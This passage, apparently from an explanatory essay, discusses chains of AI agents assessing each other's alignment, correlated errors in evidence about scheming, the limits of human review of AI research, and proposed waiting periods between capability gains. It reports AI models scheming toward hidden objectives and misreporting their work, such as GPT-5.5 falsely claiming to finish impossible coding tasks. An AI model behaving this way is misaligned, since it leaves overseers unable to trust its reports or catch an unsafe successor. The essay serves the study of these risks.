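People had decided in advance how to score every test in the August study. It is much less clear how to decide whether a new system is safe enough to trust. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain could fail at this point even if no AI system in it was trying to cause harm. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them is Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate.

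One plan uses a series of agents. Agent 1 and human researchers study how to align Agent 2, then estimate the chance that Agent 2 is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 2, which then helps to assess Agent 3. People do less of the work each time, so an error in one assessment can put an unsafe agent in charge of the next.

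Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about how researchers combine their evidence. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming. Agent 1 writes ten papers, and each reports a result that is twice as likely if the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

(0.2 / 0.8) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1 in 4,096

or about 0.02%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and if the results would then have looked good whatever the agent was like, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher, although no single paper contains a mistake.

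Human scientists share mistaken assumptions too, as when most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. But copies of one model have the same training and the same weights, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of different people. The copies can also produce far more papers than anyone could compare. If agents start to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

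Developers can reduce the problem by using models from different companies to check each other, though those models may have learned from much of the same text. They can also plant errors in a body of research and see whether the reviewers find them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team hides errors and another searches for them with help from AI.

Errors need not grow at every step, either. In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues also trained a chain of increasingly large models, using each model's labels to train the next. In chess, this recovered more of the gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. A student that is more accurate than its teacher can pass on fewer mistakes than it received. But this worked for random and clumsy errors in a game with known answers, so it gives little reassurance about a mistake that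 every model in the chain shares.

### What if nobody can check the research?

Leike's case for the automated researcher assumed that people could judge its work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that they can for what Leike calls *crisp* tasks, which have clear standards of success, such as writing the code for an experiment. They doubt that people can judge its work on many *fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a result on a small model implies for a much larger one. Experts often disagree about such questions, and whole fields have sometimes been wrong about them for decades.

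Training can make this worse. If developers reward research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with time-limited judges, RLHF had this effect on simple programs and answers to reading questions. The models that might do the research already misreport their work when it is hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

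An argument for the safety of a superhuman system might also use concepts that nobody can follow. OpenAI said in 2023 that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community. An argument that convinced the community but that few people understood would meet that standard poorly. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, even one too long for anyone to read, but no equivalent check exists for the claim that an AI system is safe.

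Scientists usually find their mistakes by building on earlier results and noticing when something doesn't work. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the first sign of a mistake might be a misaligned system already in use. This is Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try, applied to every handover in the chain. The argument is weaker for early handovers, because people can still learn from a wrong assessment if the next agent can't yet do great harm.

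Bowkis and colleagues say that neither debate nor any other existing method of scalable oversight deals properly with evidence that shares hidden assumptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading company using a scalable oversight method in production. It proposes auditing how well people understand the research that AI systems produce, and using the result to decide when automation has gone too far.

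Armstrong's rule that each AI must remain understandable to its creator was a stricter form of this idea. It would keep errors visible but greatly slow progress, so a company that followed it could fall behind one that didn't.

A more modest response is to ask the automated researcher for work people can test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that capture most of what it learned, so that human reviewers have less to check. Developers could also test whether agents reach the right conclusions on research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended. Researchers can start on both now, but neither would show that an agent's judgement remains sound on questions nobody has answered.

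### Time between one system and the next

A chain of controlled systems also takes time to build, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. More serious failures might appear only after an AI system had worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see one failure. Developers can measure most capability gains much faster.

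In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow these gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for new laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

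The restriction covers only capabilities research, so a company could use its new model for alignment research immediately. Putting alignment first would make sense for a chain in which each system helps control the next, provided that somebody had checked the model beforehand. But alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research. RLHF, for example, began as research on how to convey human goals to machines, and it also made GPT-3 a much more useful product.

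Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of only 14 days for its own models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and that it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

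Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is more positive about waiting periods but wants longer ones. The group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

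Sonnet 5 needed about 60 hours to align the early version of Opus 4.8, so a 14-day wait would allow five such attempts in a row and a 60-day wait would allow 24. That could be plenty of time to correct behaviour that existing tests measure, but it leaves little time to discover a new kind of failure. Even a 90-day wait is shorter than the time METR's time horizons take to double, which is about 3.6 months.

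The rule could also encourage companies to take steps that are too large, because a company that has to wait after each significantly better model loses less time by making a few large improvements than many small ones. In the model by Engels and colleagues, an overseer with a 400-point advantage has a 25% chance of bridging an 800-point gap in two steps, compared with 33% in four. An agency could counter this incentive by requiring longer waits after bigger jumps in capability.
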